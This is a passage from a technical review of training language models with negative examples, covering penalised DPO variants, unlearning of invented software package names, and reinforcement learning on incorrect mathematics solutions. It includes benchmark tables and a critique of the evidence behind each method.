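| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 41.84 | 39.49 | 1,909 |
| Llama 3 8B | SimPO | 44.01 | 37.65 | 1,763 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaDPO | 41.48 | 33.05 | 1,675 |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO with Penalization | 46.35 | 47.57 | 2,057 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DPO | 66.90 | 70.40 | 1,900 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SimPO | 73.08 | 66.12 | 1,754 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaDPO | 74.90 | 65.32 | 1,682 |
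| Gemma 2 9B | DPO with Penalization | 78.22 | 73.76 | 1,970 |

These figures use SimNPO as the penalty. On Llama, NPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 43.94, and unlikelihood reached 41.36, slightly below plain DPO. The best weight $\lambda$ was 1 for SimNPO and 0.01 for NPO, but the two settings start with pushes of similar size for a response of a few hundred tokens, because only SimNPO divides by the response's length.

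The two penalties differ more in how they fade. Suppose a 250-token greedy response starts with an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, and its total log-probability then falls by 60. With Sun's best settings for Llama, NPO's weight falls from 1 to 0.09, while SimNPO's first factor only falls from 1.34 to 1.23. SimNPO therefore keeps penalising the response for as long as the margin stays negative, and the gate is the main limit on the penalty.

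### Problems with the gate and the evidence

The gate compares summed log-probabilities, which tend to be higher for shorter responses. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 200 tokens with an average of −1.0. The preferred response is more likely per token, but the totals are −240 and −200, so the gate opens with a weight of 40. If the labels are swapped, the gate stays closed, even though the rejected response is now more likely per token. The penalty therefore falls mostly on prompts whose preferred response is longer.

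On such a pair, the penalty is large. With Sun's best Llama settings, a weight of 40 and the 250-token greedy response above, it initially pushes down each token with a coefficient of about 0.21, compared with 0.05 for DPO with $\beta=0.1$. This may help explain why the method's outputs were 8% longer than DPO's on Llama and 4% longer on Gemma, since the strongest penalties apply where annotators preferred a longer answer. Sun did not test a gate based on averages, which would be the obvious check.

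The experiments also do not match the argument for the method. Both models were trained on pairs that Meng and colleagues had built from those models' own samples, so the data already contained typical outputs of the reference policy. The greedy response may closely resemble the preferred one, and then the penalty works against DPO. A developer could avoid some of this by scoring each greedy response with the reward model that labelled the pairs and penalising it only if it scores below the preferred response. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar safeguard when training language models to recommend products. A second, smaller recommender estimates the probability that each negative is a true negative, and doubtful negatives get a smaller target margin.

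SimNPO's 2.3-point lead over SimPO on Llama is promising but uncertain, because Sun chose the settings on the benchmark used for the final results, and the fifth-best SimNPO setting scored 43.52, below SimPO. On Gemma, the five best settings all beat every baseline, which is stronger evidence. Every weighting function Sun tried used the same gate, so the results do not show whether the gate helps. Sun also did not test penalising a response other than the greedy one, so it is unclear whether that choice matters.

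The evaluation also uses only one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Penalising a model's most likely answers could easily harm its performance on mathematics or factual questions, where the most likely answer is often the only correct one. Sun suggests testing reasoning, factuality and safety, and examining when a greedy response is good enough to keep.

### Suppressing invented software packages

Negatives are much easier to choose when a program can check them. Code-writing models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it. In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop inventing Python packages, using a copy of the official registry to check each name.

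Adaptive Unlearning applies NPO to invented names, supervised training to real names and a further supervised term to all other tokens in each response. An earlier version applied no loss to the other tokens, and the model's coding ability fell severely. The model trains repeatedly on one batch of its own responses before writing new ones, and it rewords prompts that no longer produce invented names. With a single pass over each batch, 13.8% of the names were still invented, compared with 4.0% after 14 passes.

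The table shows the share of package names that were invented and the average score on four coding tests for two DeepSeek-Coder models.

| Training | 7B: invented | 7B: coding | 16B: invented | 16B: coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 67.0 | 27.8% | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2% | 67.0 | 13.8% | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2% | 66.1 | 17.6% | 76.2 |
| Adaptive Unlearning without training on real names | 12.4% | 68.7 | 7.1% | 62.0 |
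| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6% | 68.6 | 6.1% | 73.2 |

Gradient ascent did no measurable harm to coding ability here, probably because it acted only on the few tokens in invented names. On the 16B model, penalising invented names without rewarding real ones removed most of the inventions but lowered coding ability by 15 points. Rewarding real names as well recovered 11 of those points.

Spracklen and colleagues ran a narrow test, training on 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names and testing on 40 rewordings of the same prompts. They describe the change as confined to package recommendations, but the 7B model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.99 on general instructions, compared with 1.42 on package questions and 0.08 on code. If an attacker has already registered an invented name, the registry check treats it as real, and the training makes the model recommend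 it more often.

### Wrong answers in online reinforcement learning

Solutions to mathematics problems can also be checked automatically, and online reinforcement learning does this on fresh samples throughout training. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested learning from correct and incorrect solutions separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight solutions to each and updating the model on either only the correct ones or only the incorrect ones. The comparison includes GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each solution relative to the others for the same problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 256 attempts.

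| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Incorrect, plus correct at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training only by penalising incorrect solutions nearly matched GRPO's accuracy on single attempts. It also kept the variety that lets a model find a rare correct solution, while training on correct solutions alone reduced that variety. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small, and the test has only 30 problems.

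This is a negative-only loss without a reference policy, yet the model did not collapse as it does under gradient ascent in unlearning. The main difference is that the negatives come from the model's recent samples. Once the model stops making a mistake, the mistake no longer appears in those samples and training stops lowering its probability. Clipping also stops training from lowering a token's probability further once it has fallen by 20% since the solutions were sampled. The lost probability goes mostly to other likely tokens, which are often correct in a well-trained mathematics model.

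The protection is temporary. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on incorrect solutions alone, but not when training also included correct solutions at one-tenth weight. They worked mainly with Qwen models that were already strong at mathematics. A weaker model might have fewer good alternatives to receive the probability taken from incorrect solutions.

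Negative updates can also keep correct answers from becoming more likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to one question at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. For some questions it barely rose, and for others it fell. For most of these solutions, it rose much more when the researchers removed the negative updates. The worst cases had incorrect solutions that were nearly right, or that gave the right answer in the wrong format. Likelihood displacement can therefore occur even when every response comes from the current policy. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools and finds that incorrect responses do more harm when the policy gives them a low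 probability or when they resemble correct ones.

Dropping the negative updates lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics tests from 41.1 to 39.8. Deng and colleagues instead reduced the penalty on tokens in incorrect solutions when their hidden embeddings closely matched those of tokens in correct ones. These tokens are often valid steps that both solutions share. The change raised average scores by 0.8 to 2.4 points, but the evidence is weak. The largest gain, on a 3-billion-parameter model, comes entirely from five more correct answers on a 40-question test. *GAW-PO* (2026) applies the same idea to DPO, reducing the penalty on rejected tokens when suppressing them would interfere with preferred behaviour.

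Removing near-misses from the data would avoid the displacement but also discard useful examples. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that models learn much more from near-misses than from random errors, and it trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. If that evidence is right, lowering the penalty on the steps a near-miss shares with a correct solution is better than removing the near-miss.
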